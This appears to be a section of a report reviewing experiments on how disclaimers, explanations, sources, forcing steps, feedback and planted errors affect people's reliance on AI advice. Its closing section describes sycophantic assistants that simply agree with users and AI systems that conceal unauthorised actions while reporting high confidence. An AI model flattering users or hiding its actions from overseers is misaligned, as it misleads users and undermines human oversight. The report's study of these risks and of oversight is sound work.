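Most AI assistants carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. Bo and colleagues tested a longer version that reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. They compared it with shading doubtful words and with giving advice that argued for an answer without stating it. Working on their own, 400 participants each answered two questions from the American law school entrance test, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random, and answered again. The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the one the advice supported.

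| What came with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. The other two mostly made people follow less advice, whether it was right or wrong. The disclaimer's success seems to contradict the prediction that general warnings change little. It may have helped here, despite giving no specific information, because the question and the argument were both on the screen, so someone who took the warning seriously could reread them and find the flaw.

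The disclaimer helped much less when participants could not check the advice in this way. In a second task, they estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar from photographs, and no remedy significantly improved the balance between using good and bad advice. The disclaimer's success on the logic questions may be luck, because it was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of that balance. The session also lasted only about ten minutes, whereas a homeowner who uses an assistant every day will see the same disclaimer hundreds of times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing it, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

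More instruction does not fully protect people either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors for a randomly chosen half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped.

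### Explanations and sources

A user who reads an AI's explanation may spot the error if the reasoning is bad, and has a better reason to accept the answer if the reasoning is good. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 American adults. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

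| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, so they helped people tell them apart. But people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources, and sources made them more confident in their final answers even when the AI was wrong. People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

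Sources have an advantage over the model's own confidence because someone else wrote them. A user who opens the tax office's page can find that it contradicts the assistant. The sources in this trial were real and relevant, but language models also cite works that don't exist or don't support the claim. Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claim. A user who never opens the links sees them only as another sign that the answer is reliable.

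Some explanations exposed the error. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants were more accurate when an explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations had a contradiction, and a better model would presumably produce fewer contradictions, making its remaining errors harder to see.

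Whether explanations help also depends on how much effort it takes to check them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. But making a check quicker doesn't guarantee that people do it well. *HoT* (2025) describes an experiment in which 63 students judged a model's answers, some with highlights linking the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights cut the time per answer by almost a quarter. With highlights, students recognised 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, little better than chance.

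Experts can get more from an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of the latter gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. A list of five possible diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy, although doctors are used to the format. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, the list also made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

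A radiologist can check each step of an AI's explanation against the scan and years of experience. The homeowner has nothing comparable, so a step-by-step account of tax law may persuade her without helping her tell whether it is right. An explanation is useful to her only if it ends in something she can verify, such as the date on her bill.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of an answer. The interface might make users wait, commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or consider why the AI could be wrong. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. Unlike a confidence score, such a step does not depend on the AI's ability to detect its own errors.

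*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People often found the most effective steps the most frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that watches its satisfaction ratings has little reason to keep those steps.

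Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing steps reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The steps did worst with people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need the most help. People can also over-rely on AI after committing to an answer first. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' trial answered before seeing any advice, yet on the logic questions, those who saw plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice that differed from their own answer.

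Forcing can also reduce the use of good advice. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, one group saw the AI's calculation without the last step, so they had to work out its estimate themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Participants spent longer on the advice, and some probably decided that finishing the sum wasn't worth the effort. Undecided households in Ireland may have put off a radon test for a similar reason when their letter included a map to study.

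### When the AI silently agrees

Some systems show a message only when their answer differs from the user's. This avoids needless messages but gives the user a distorted view of the system's accuracy. Suppose she is right on 80% of two-option questions and the system on 90%, with independent errors. Their answers differ on 26% of questions, and the system is right on 69% of those. If she judges the system only by those questions, she will think it much less reliable than it is.

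*When AI Stays Silent* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) reports a flight simulation in which 44 people made 150 decisions about avoiding bad weather. They then made 20 more with a system that recommended a different choice when it disagreed with theirs and gave no message when it agreed. People who rejected a larger share of its recommendations trusted it less (a correlation of −0.62), and people who accepted more trusted it more (0.47). Trust was not associated with how often the system silently agreed with them (−0.02).

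The researchers conclude that hidden agreement has little effect on trust and that explicit feedback may help people calibrate their trust. But people who distrusted the system from the start would also have rejected more of its advice, so the correlations don't show what caused the trust. Nobody in the study saw a message confirming agreement, and the results don't separate right advice from wrong, so the effect of displaying agreement on over-reliance and under-reliance is unknown.

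A display of agreement would also require the system to form its opinion independently of the user's. The 150 earlier decisions served to elicit participants' knowledge, and if the system learned from them, its agreement may show only that a participant was being consistent. With a sycophantic assistant, the display would be worse than no display, because it would present the user's own opinion as confirmation. A designer could avoid this by having the system record its answer before it sees the user's.

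### Feedback, spot checks and planted errors

Ground-truth feedback has produced the clearest improvement in calibration. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied more on a good adviser than on a bad one only when they learned the correct answers. People also respond to errors they can see for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. The more errors people observed, the less they used it. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

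Feedback on past answers doesn't show users which of the next ones are wrong. A confidence score is meant to do that, but users who see only scores can't tell whether the scores are reliable. Participants in the betting game got both scores and feedback, and they became good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Outside experiments, users mostly have to get feedback by spot-checking the AI's output themselves. There seem to be no trials of whether people who do this rely on AI more appropriately. The feedback experiments suggest that they would, but participants in those experiments learned the result every time without any effort. Spot checks give slower and less complete information, and people have to remember to do them.

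An organisation can go further and plant errors to see whether its staff notice them. So far, researchers have mostly used planted errors to measure reliance rather than improve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

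Planting errors among the answers reviewers check could let them estimate how many errors they miss, which they can't do from ordinary checking alone. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors and an employee catches 12, or 60%. If the employee also finds six genuine errors, there were probably about ten, so she missed about four. With so few planted errors the estimate is rough, and the true number of genuine errors could easily be anywhere from seven to 17. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help her stay alert.

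The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. A manager who planted only wrong numbers would therefore overestimate how well her staff notice missing information. She would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it.

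No trial seems to have tested whether planting errors in AI output helps users calibrate their trust. In a good trial, researchers would plant errors for a random half of reviewers, tell them afterwards which ones they had missed, and then count how much right and wrong output each half accepted over the following months. The trial would have to last that long to show whether the reviewers had become more discerning or merely more suspicious.

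### Sycophancy and concealed misbehaviour

Nearly all of these trials used wrong answers to factual, logical or medical questions, so they are evidence about silent errors. The main exception is the trial of a warning label for sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the label lowered people's trust in a chatbot but did not significantly change the chatbot's influence on them or make them feel any less understood or cared for. They suggest that sycophancy may work through those feelings, while a label affects only people's considered opinion of the chatbot. People may also accept that others are easily flattered but doubt that they themselves are.

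Some remedies for silent errors could make sycophancy worse. Asking users to commit to an answer first gives them something to compare with the AI's, but if they type their answer into the chat, a sycophantic assistant may simply agree with it. Writing it down elsewhere would avoid this. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. Users can change their phrasing immediately, and doing so can reduce the sycophancy itself instead of warning them about it.

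Sources protect users less from flattery than from invented facts, because an assistant can support a user's opinion by citing only the true facts that favour it. Feedback is also harder to get, since disputes such as a quarrel between neighbours have no published answer to check against. *AI Watchdog* notes that researchers had apparently not yet tested forcing steps against manipulation in longer conversations. The interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics did reduce the chatbot's influence.

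Concealed misbehaviour makes any signal from the model less reliable, because a system that hides what it did could also give its report a high confidence score. Independent logs are still available, but they help only if somebody reads them closely. A company could test its staff by planting an unauthorised action in an agent's log and seeing who notices. It would also need to count how often staff raise false alarms.
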